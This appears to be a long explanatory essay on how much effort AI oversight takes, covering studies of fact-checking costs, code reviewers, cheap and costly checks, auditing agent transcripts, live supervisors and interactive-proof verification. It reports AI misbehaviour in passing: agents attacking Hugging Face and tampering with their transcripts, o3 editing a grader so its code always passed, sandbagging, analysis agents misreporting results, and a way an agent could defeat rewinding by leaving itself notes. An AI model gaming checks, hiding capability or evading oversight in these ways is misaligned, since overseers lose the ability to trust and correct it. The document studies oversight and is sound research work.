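Very high ratios come from *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of misinformation. *VEX-Bench* asked seven models for false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, using seven prompting methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then fact-checked the articles with web search. The table gives average costs per article in US cents. The last column is calculated from the published costs and leaves out the price of the searches.

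| Writer | Writing | Checking | Ratio | Ratio without searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 | 49 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 | 57 |
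| All articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 | 4.4 |

The two ratios above 100 are mostly due to cheap writing. Grok's articles cost 40% more to check than Gemini's, but each Gemini article cost about 33 times as much to write, so Grok's ratio of checking cost to writing cost is 47 times as high.

Even the average depends on how it is calculated. The overall figure of 12.4 is the average checking cost divided by the average writing cost. Averaging the seven models' ratios instead would give 54, because the two models with the lowest writing costs dominate that average.

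The ratio of checking cost to writing cost varied less between prompting methods. Asking directly for a misleading article had a ratio of 21.9, five other methods had ratios between 13.7 and 17.4, and a method called ISC had the lowest, at 8.1. ISC's articles cost the most to check, at 23 cents, but its ratio was low because it succeeded about equally often with all seven models, and the expensive ones raised its average writing cost. The averages cover only usable articles, so they leave out the cost of refusals and failed attempts.

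The checking costs are estimates. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, which implies between four and five searches per article, and estimated the model's cost from the length of its transcript. The second estimate probably leaves out some of the text that the checker reprocessed at each step.

Prices distort the ratio in the opposite direction when a weaker model oversees a stronger one. A weak reviewer usually costs much less than a strong model, so the ratio can be low even if the reviewer understands little of what it reads.

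Fact-checking may also be an unusually hard case. The checker can't find a web page showing that an expert was invented, so it has to keep searching until it gives up. Distorted articles are also difficult to check because most of their claims are true. The checker found support for about 96% of the claims in genuine articles, and for 83% after models distorted the articles with one of the methods.

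### Checking code on a smaller budget

The case that checking takes less effort than producing the work is stronger for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-chosen checks.

To test whether checking takes fewer tokens than producing the work, researchers gave their code reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, different token budgets. They used problems that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe problems with a small fraction of the tokens that the author model had used. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms.

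This is encouraging, but the test includes only problems that an earlier model had found, so it can't measure how often the reviewer misses problems that models tend to overlook. Performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. The reviewer and the author are the same underlying model, so the test compares budgets and provides little evidence about weaker reviewers.

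Checking can still cost more than production when a reviewer has to read many attempts. In *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent made 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, using about 850,000 tokens per task. The usual way to choose among them has four stages:

1. A language model reads every attempt and keeps the best half.
2. The project's existing tests filter the remaining patches.
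3. A model writes new tests, which filter them further.
4. The scores from the first stage decide among the patches that are left.

This takes 1,035,000 tokens per task, including those for writing tests, so the checking ratio is about 1.2. Most of these tokens are used in the first stage, where the reviewer reads everything the agent wrote and all the output it received.

LatentSift replaces this reading with a filter that uses no extra tokens. The filter takes the numerical states that the agent's model computed while working and compares them with states from earlier successful and failed attempts. A language model still scores the half that the filter keeps. This cuts the total by 62%, to 392,000 tokens, and lowers the ratio to about 0.46. The share of tasks solved by the chosen patch rises from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of four tasks out of 500.

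Much of the saving doesn't depend on a clever filter. Among tasks with at least one correct patch, the half of the attempts that LatentSift kept contained a correct patch 97.7% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a random half. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps gave a success rate of 58.4%. When the pool contains several correct patches, a filter can discard many attempts and still keep at least one correct patch.

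A better first-stage reader can also be worth the extra tokens. With a second agent, the best language model that Han and colleagues tried in that role led to 49.7% of tasks solved, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift, but used about twice as many tokens. LatentSift also needs access to the internal states of the model under review, which limits where it can be used. It chooses a patch without showing that the patch is right, and about 40% of the first agent's chosen patches were wrong.

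Another way to save money is to check only a few steps while the agent is working. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The table shows the results for an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7.

| Checking | Steps with alternatives | Tasks solved | Total cost, relative to no checking |
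|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Small model, selected steps | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Small model, every step | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Agent's own model, every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |

Checking every step more than doubled the cost and helped little or not at all. A trial with one run per setting suggests the timing of checks matters. The agent solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the cost when it was checked only as it was finishing, and 75.0% at 1.39 times the cost when it was checked every fifth step. But the differences in both trials are weak evidence, because they are less than two percentage points and results for a single setting varied by roughly 0.7 to 1.9 points between runs.

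The figure of 1.09 is also somewhat too low, because Zou and colleagues leave out the small model's computation. That model has to score an action at every step, including the 96.6% of steps where it doesn't trigger a request for alternatives.

### Combining a cheap check with a costly one

An overseer who has an unreliable check that takes little effort and a reliable check that takes a lot must decide when to use the reliable one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for this decision when the unreliable check gives each answer a score $w$ between 0 and 1. They first assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right.

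Let $S$ be the price of the costly check, $A$ the harm from accepting a wrong answer, and $R$ the loss from rejecting a right one. Accepting an answer then costs $A(1-w)$ on average, rejecting it costs $Rw$, and escalating it to the costly check costs $S$. The best policy takes the cheapest of the three:

$$\text{expected cost} = \min\{\,A(1-w),\; Rw,\; S\,\}$$

The overseer should therefore reject if $w$ is below $S/R$, accept if it is above $1 - S/A$, and escalate to the more demanding check in between. If $S/R$ is not below $1 - S/A$, that check is never worth running.

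Suppose an engineer's check of a patch costs $5, accepting a bad patch costs $50, and rejecting a good one costs $20. The overseer should then reject patches that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.90, and send the rest to the engineer. Suppose also that there are 100 patches, of which 40 score 0.95, 30 score 0.60, and 30 score 0.10, and that the cheap check costs 10 cents per patch.

- Accepting the first 40 lets through two bad patches, which costs $100.
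- Escalating the middle 30 costs $150.
- Rejecting the last 30 wastes three good patches, which costs $60.
- The cheap checks cost $10.

The total is $320. The table compares this with using only one of the checks, assuming that the costly one is always right.

| Policy | Total cost | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | $530 | 95% | 36% |
| Costly check on everything | $500 | 100% | 0% |
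| Both, with the two thresholds | $320 | 95% | 5% |

A low-effort check needs both calibration and what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that many scores are close to 0 or 1. A check that gave every patch a score of 0.59, the overall share of good patches, would be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer would have to escalate every patch.

Overconfident scores are worse than vague ones. If only 70% of the patches scored at 0.95 were good, the overseer would let through 12 bad patches instead of two, and the total would rise to $820, far more than the cost of checking everything. This could realistically happen when strong models write the patches, since verifiers often accept their mistakes.

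Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed a method that doesn't assume calibrated scores. The user sets a limit for each type of error. The method sends a small random share of the confident cases to the more demanding check, because otherwise the wrong answers it accepted would go unnoticed. If too many wrong answers score above the upper threshold, the method raises that threshold. The limits apply to the average over all cases, so errors may still be concentrated in one kind of problem.

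In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini solved small sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit. GPT-4o-mini solved 33.6% of the puzzles with only the low-effort check and 44.2% with the high-effort check on every step, which took 5.32 high-effort checks per puzzle. With both error limits set to 1%, the combined method solved 43.1% using 2.87 high-effort checks per puzzle, which is 90% of the improvement with 54% of the high-effort checks.

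The saving was smaller on the hardest problems from the MATH collection, where the combined method got 60% right with two resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. Scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on those problems, averaging 0.64 for right answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

The costly check in these experiments had the answer key, so it represents an expert who never makes mistakes. Real expert checks do make mistakes. *BudgetVerify* (2026) found that sending some financial questions to cheaper checks sometimes gave higher accuracy than using the strongest check on all of them, possibly because the strongest check sometimes changed answers that were already right.

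### Inspecting an analysis or reproducing it

When work has neither tests nor an answer key, an overseer has to either read it critically or redo it. Chen and colleagues' task-writing system uses the second approach. One agent writes a reference analysis from excerpts of public documents. Another receives the same excerpts and a description of the required outputs, but not the conclusions, and derives them independently. A third agent compares the two and decides whether any difference is due to a flaw in the original or a mistake in the reproduction.

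To test whether simple inspection would have been enough, Chen and colleagues collected 133 defects that this process had found, 56 in finance and 77 in law. They showed the flawed analyses and the excerpts to an inspector that had the same model and budget as the reproduction. A second inspector then read the first one's report and looked again.

| | Defects | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
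| Finance | 56 | 35 | 3 | 18 |
| Law | 77 | 41 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 133 | 76 (57%) | 15 (11%) | 42 (32%) |

The inspectors were good at noticing missing evidence and wrong numbers, but they missed 16 of 28 defects in analyses that were consistent but overlooked another reasonable answer. Of the 42 defects they missed overall, 29 had required a change to the main conclusion.

For example, one question elsewhere in the project asked for a ranking of changes in electricity capacity. The scoring rules accepted only a ranking by absolute size, but ranking by percentage gives a different order. A reader who follows the original analysis can find every number correct without noticing the ambiguity, and several earlier checks did miss it. Someone who starts from the question might well rank by percentage, and the different order would reveal the ambiguity.

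The comparison favours reproduction because it includes only the 133 defects that reproduction found, so reproduction scores 100% by construction. Inspection may find defects that reproduction misses, for example when both agents misread the same excerpt. The experiment also doesn't measure the inspectors' false alarms. A fairer test would plant defects in advance and use both methods to look for them.

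The equal budget is also only approximate. Two inspectors worked on each case, while reproduction needs a third agent for the comparison.

A weaker overseer may be unable to reproduce the work, because that requires the ability to do it. Having the relevant excerpts makes reproduction easier, but the agents in this experiment all ran on the same strong model, so it didn't test whether a weaker one could manage. An overseer that often got the analysis wrong would often disagree with the original, and someone would have to work out which result was right each time.

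### What does the money buy?

A reviewer that accepts or rejects everything without reading it has a checking ratio of zero, so a low ratio is good only if the catch rate is also high and the false-alarm rate is low.

The difference can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patches are wrong, each patch costs $1 to produce, and each rejected patch takes $5 of an engineer's time.

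| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per patch | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong patches caught | 30 | 90 |
| Rejected patches for the engineer | 210 | 108 |
| Total cost, with the engineer's time | $1,150 | $1,040 |
| Cost per wrong patch caught | $38 | $12 |

The ratio is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B if we count only the reviewer's price. But B catches three times as many errors, and it costs less overall because A's false alarms take up so much of the engineer's time.

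Trębacz and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide when their reviewer should comment at all. If a comment is correct with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$p \times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking the comment} - (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth making when $p$, the probability that it is correct, is above 21%. OpenAI's reviewer seems to exceed that threshold. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and after 53% of its comments on human-written changes, though a code change is only a rough sign that a comment was right.

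The value of a check also depends on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking citations with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as using simple rule-based tools. It concludes that the expense is worthwhile mainly where wrong citations are common or a person later filters out the false alarms.

In Chen and colleagues' project, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each reviewed 50 finance tasks and found all five of the problems that experts had found, but they also raised nine and seven false alarms, respectively. An expert who looked only at the flagged tasks would have had 14 or 12 to examine instead of 50. But if only 1% of the tasks had problems and a reviewer had Fable's false-alarm rate of 20%, only one in 21 flagged tasks would have a real problem, even if the reviewer never missed one.

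## What does it take to inspect long records of agent activity?

A person could read any of the patches, proofs and articles discussed so far in full, but agents that work for hours or days can leave records too long for anyone to read.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives detailed figures for the effort the investigation took.

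The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million (a guess, because the exact lengths aren't public), the transcripts contained 6.5 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them once.

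The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main method, which they called a sweep, looked for one kind of behaviour at a time:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant entries, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, going back to the transcripts where necessary.
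3. The analysis agent wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable cases.
4. The researchers read the report and checked some of the passages themselves.

They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. If the set holds 6.5 billion tokens, which is my guess, reading it twelve times would take about 33 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the last.

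The investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model), which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, but the total includes repeated sweeps and work on the message board, so reading a transcript once cost much less.

### When the analysts are unreliable too

Even with more computing power, people still needed to read the analysis. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of the final output from three of the twelve sweeps.

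METR also couldn't rely on the reports without checking them. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. METR expects that other errors remain and believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

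GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that the researchers couldn't query. They give no measure that ranks the two models, so the case doesn't show whether a weaker model can inspect a stronger one's records. The researchers didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

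A sweep can also miss what it isn't designed to find. An early sweep for deception missed one form of tampering with the transcripts. After the researchers came across examples, they ran a sweep for tampering and found at least 96 cases.

A small random sample gave the researchers a better check on whether their records were complete. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, they drew 100 messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the source of only three. OpenAI later found six with a more thorough search, so the agent had missed at least half of the sources it could have found. The test still correctly indicated that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

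OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the original set of 285. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. Reading the original set more carefully could not have shown how much was missing.

### How often do AI auditors catch bad runs?

METR's researchers couldn't calculate a catch rate because nobody knew everything the transcripts contained. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used labelled logs from MALT, a collection that METR published in 2025. The logs show leading models of the time working on software and AI research tasks, and human reviewers had marked misbehaviour in some of the logs.

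The study tested five auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's original prompt to keep the results comparable.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its program so that the program would always pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every auditor recognised this as cheating.

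The best auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging cases, in which an agent hides what it can do. In most of these cases, the experimenters had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces, so the detection rate may be different.

The labels also limit what the test can measure. If the human reviewers missed a subtle case, an auditor that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm, and one that misses it is scored as correct.

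The study provides little evidence about auditors weaker than the agents they read. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all released after the agents in the logs. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, is the only auditor that was probably weaker than many of those agents. The high catch rates are for the strongest auditors, so they don't show how well a weak one would do.

### How many flagged runs must a person read?

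Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch every bad run produces many more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the result at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, or 2.5 flagged runs per real problem. The number depends heavily on how common bad runs are. If $b$ is the share of runs that are bad, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

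$$\text{flagged runs per real problem} = \frac{bc + (1-b)f}{bc}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 runs, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of bad runs | Bad runs caught | Bad runs missed | False alarms | Flagged runs per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 63 |

If 1% of runs are bad and a person spends half an hour on each flagged run, the review takes 2,875 hours and still misses 200 bad runs. Half an hour is very little for a transcript of several million tokens, so the person would see only the passages the auditor picked out.

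When bad runs are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than raising the catch rate. In the middle row, catching every bad run would lower the number of flagged runs per real problem only from 7.2 to about 6, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would lower it to 2.2. Having a second auditor with the same rates recheck the flagged runs could lower it from 7.2 to 1.4 if the two auditors' errors were independent, but the overall catch rate would fall to 64%. Goel and colleagues' work on shared mistakes suggests that the second auditor would probably repeat some of the first one's false alarms, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

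Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An estimate needs no review of individual runs if the auditor's error rates are known:

$$b = \frac{\text{share of runs flagged} - f}{c - f}$$

In the middle row, the auditor flags 5.75% of runs, and the formula correctly gives 1% as the share of bad runs. But if the true false-alarm rate were 4.5% and the overseer assumed 5%, the same 5.75% would mean that nearly 1.7% of runs were bad. For rare behaviour, it would be safer to have a person read a random sample of the flagged runs as well.

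### Measuring the damage a supervisor prevents

An auditor that reads a finished record may find a problem too late to prevent it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested supervisors that watch a run as it happens. The supervised agents, called workers, handle refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. Before each action that can't be undone, the supervisor sees everything the worker has done so far and either allows the action or replaces it with a different one. The supervisor can intervene only once per run.

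Because the shop is a deterministic program, software can restore it to exactly the state it was in before the intervention. The same worker then continues from the supervisor's action five times. It also continues five times from its own original action, which serves as a placebo because the worker might have recovered without help. The score is

$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

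One case shows why the placebo matters. A worker had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. In a separate test, 13 models saw the whole failed run and each proposed one correction. Nine replaced the email, and the worker then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The worker then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five without the change, so the correction scored −60 points.

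The live test had 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The net score averages causal repair over all 87 runs, after subtracting five points for every intervention.

| Supervisor | Causal repair on failing runs | False alarms | Net score | Output tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | 8,660 |
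| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | 1,008 |

The two highest-scoring supervisors are both from smaller product tiers, and their scores are too close to separate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a low-cost supervisor, but four of the five supervisors come from smaller tiers, so the comparison mainly shows that the one larger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did badly.

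The workers weren't stronger than the supervisors either. They were all small models running without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. When it supervised those runs, it was correcting its own mistakes with much more reasoning. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that a weak supervisor can prevent a stronger agent's mistakes.

The mix of runs also favours intervention, since 71% of them were going to fail. With the study's deduction of five points per intervention, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains an average of 38.5 points on failing runs and loses 0.6 on successful ones, assuming its false alarms do no other harm. It would therefore lose points overall if fewer than about 1.5% of runs were going to fail. That threshold is very rough because it is based on three false alarms in 25 runs.

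### Does more reasoning make a better supervisor?

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about six times as many tokens per check as GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote about nine times as many. Across the five supervisors, the rank correlation between tokens per check and net score is 0.8. With only five models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least this high about one time in 15.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the better results, because the models also differ in their training and in how they intervene. All five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in when they acted and what they did. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to act early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. A worker that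 reads the right document can still make the same mistake later.

GPT-6.1 Sol could identify more about the failures than its live score suggests. It scored 45.2 points on causal repair when it was given the complete runs and told that they had failed, compared with 30.6 as a live supervisor. None of the other three models that did both tasks showed a significant difference.

Testing the effect of reasoning requires running the same model at different levels of effort. Canale and Soulis did this only for the diagnosis of complete runs, with mixed results:

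| Model | Reasoning tokens, lower → higher effort | Causal repair, lower → higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3,921 → 47,602 | +32.3 → +47.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 283 → 3,385 | +40.6 → +45.2 |

In both cases the model used about 12 times as many tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 clearly improved, while GPT-6.1 Sol's gain could easily be due to chance. More reasoning might help GPT-6.1 Sol as a live supervisor, but it was already at its maximum effort setting and wrote only about 1,000 tokens per check.

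The runs were also short, averaging about 14,000 tokens when complete, so a supervisor can easily reread the whole run at every check. Rereading everything that often wouldn't be practical for transcripts as long as those in METR's investigation.

### Checking whether people understand the work

AI companies face a similar problem in their own research, because AI systems produce code and experiments faster than people can review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person can do that without understanding the work in detail.

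The proposal is to test the people directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question those responsible for it. The format resembles the oral defence of a thesis, and nobody may use AI during it. The required depth depends on the subject:

- The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does, and how the work was carried out.
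- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- It doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands.

No single person has to know everything, but someone responsible has to understand each key aspect. If the group fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. A group that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release and has to withdraw the affected releases.

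The proposal reports that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. It offers this as evidence that human review is becoming less thorough. But comment counts are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers understand the code, since a reviewer can read it carefully and leave no comment.

As with the Django patch, people can also understand what a piece of work is meant to do and still miss its errors. An audit would more reliably expose a team that had approved work without reading it than one that had understood the work's purpose but missed its errors.

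Auditing a sample keeps the effort manageable, but it reliably reveals only widespread problems. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have about an 89% chance of including at least one piece it doesn't understand. If it doesn't understand 1%, the chance is about 10%.

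## How might the effort needed grow as the gap in ability widens?

Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. An overseer could make up for a low catch rate by checking more often. Suppose it reviews each solution $k$ times and rejects the solution if it finds an error in any of the reviews. If each review has a catch rate of $c$ and the outcomes of the reviews are independent, a wrong solution is accepted with probability $(1-c)^k$. Getting this probability below 1% takes 5 reviews at a catch rate of 68% and 25 reviews at 17%.

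The extra reviews also reject more correct work. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per review, 5 reviews reject about 10% of correct solutions and 25 reviews reject about 40%. Real reviews would probably miss more errors than independent ones, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes from one review to the next.

In this kind of review, the effort grows because the check becomes less effective as the model being checked becomes more capable. Interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science, can avoid this problem for some claims. A verifier with limited ability questions a powerful prover, choosing the questions so that a false claim is likely to fail however capable the prover is.

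### How repeated questions reduce error

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then has to say whether the balls changed places, which is easy if they differ in colour, but if they don't, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time.

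A false claim passes ten such rounds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A cleverer friend does no better, because there is no difference to see. Passing all ten rounds therefore gives the colour-blind person strong evidence for something they can't observe.

This depends on the coin toss staying secret. Suppose one dishonest friend in ten can see the toss in a mirror and so passes every round. The table shows how often a false claim survives.

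| Rounds | No mirror | Mirror in one case out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

After one round, the errors in the two columns are nearly the same. After ten, the error in the second column is about a hundred times as high, and more rounds hardly reduce it. A reviewer's blind spot has the same effect as the mirror, because a wrong solution that exploits it will pass the tenth review as easily as the first.

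### What a person's checks must guarantee

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, applies this idea to a person questioning a language model. Each check the model passes adds evidence for its claim. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or the allowed rounds run out.

The probability of accepting a false claim then has a fixed upper limit, whatever strategy the model uses. The rounds don't have to be independent, and later questions can respond to earlier answers. But each check needs a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, and this limit must hold whatever the earlier questions and answers were. The rate at which the person makes mistakes while checking also needs a known limit. The theory assumes both limits, so anyone applying it has to justify them for their task.

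Random choice sometimes provides the first limit. The paper's example is a conference schedule that must meet $J$ requirements, such as never placing a speaker in two places at once. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, checking a requirement at random finds a violation with probability at least $1/J$.

That limit can be too weak to save any effort. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, an organiser who picks a requirement at random each time needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, while checking every requirement takes only 100. If the schedule breaks 10 of the 100, 29 random checks are enough, as they would be if it broke 1,000 of 10,000. Sampling therefore saves effort when a false claim implies many faults, but not when there may be only one.

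Some tasks have checks that are likely to expose even a single error. To test whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. For 100-by-100 matrices, this check takes at most 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million to compute the product by the usual method.

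Smaller checks can also suit a person with limited attention. Under the paper's assumptions about mental effort, five random checks of a matrix product meet the targets for accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, while full multiplication with the same total effort does not. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since nobody measured how reliably people carry out these checks.

The paper's experiments used only models, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that a prover had been told to defend. These tests provide little evidence about the guarantee, because there is no known limit on how often a model acting as verifier accepts a false claim.

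### Restarting the model between questions

An overseer who controls the computer running a model can save the model's state and restore it later, which isn't possible with a person. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to greatly reduce the verifier's work. Each time the overseer restores the model, it has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

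The method, published in October 2026, covers long computations that sometimes call on an outside source of answers, such as a human judgment or a database. One of the paper's examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. Simplified, the protocol has four steps:

1. The model carries out the computation and prepares a full record of it, including every answer from the outside source. It encodes the record so that a few small samples can reveal whether the whole is consistent.
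2. The verifier saves the model's state at this point.
3. The verifier asks for one small piece of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. It uses these pieces to check that the record follows the rules of the computation.
4. It picks some of the recorded outside answers at random and compares them with the real source.

The last step works only if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the outside answers are wrong. A false result therefore requires a larger share of wrong answers, which random sampling can easily detect. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, sampling 90 answers gives a 99% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the computation used ten thousand human judgments or ten million.

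Let $n$ be the length of the input, $m$ the length of the output, and $S$ the number of steps in the computation. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main theorem gives these costs:

| Part of the work | Cost grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| One-time preparation by the verifier | $n + m + S$ |
| Verifier's time for each result | $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$ |
| Outside answers the verifier must obtain | $1/\varepsilon$ |
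| Honest model's time | $n + m + S + 1/\varepsilon$ |

A false result passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the model has unlimited computing power. Ten separate runs lower this bound to 1 in 59,049. After the preparation, the verifier's work depends on $S$ only through logarithmic factors, so a much longer computation takes hardly more effort to check. The preparation takes about as long as the computation, so it saves effort only when the overseer checks the same computation on many inputs.

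In a small experiment, the outside source was a simple program that uses six pixels of a handwritten digit to guess whether it is, say, a 7. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses. The verifier needed a median of about 76 guesses regardless of the size of the vote, with about a one in a trillion chance of error. For the largest vote, the verifier took an eighth of the time needed to run the vote directly. But the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run, so the method moved effort from the verifier to the prover and increased the total.

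A majority vote is an unusually favourable case. Many important judgments aren't robust. For example, one email can prove that a company broke the law, and a single integer refutes the Django patch. When one wrong answer can change the result, $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than one divided by the number of outside answers, and the saving disappears.

The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the restart doesn't erase. An agent with access to the internet or a shared file could leave itself notes about earlier questions. The agents in METR's investigation shared a message board, so the verifier would have had to block access to the board or restore it along with the models.

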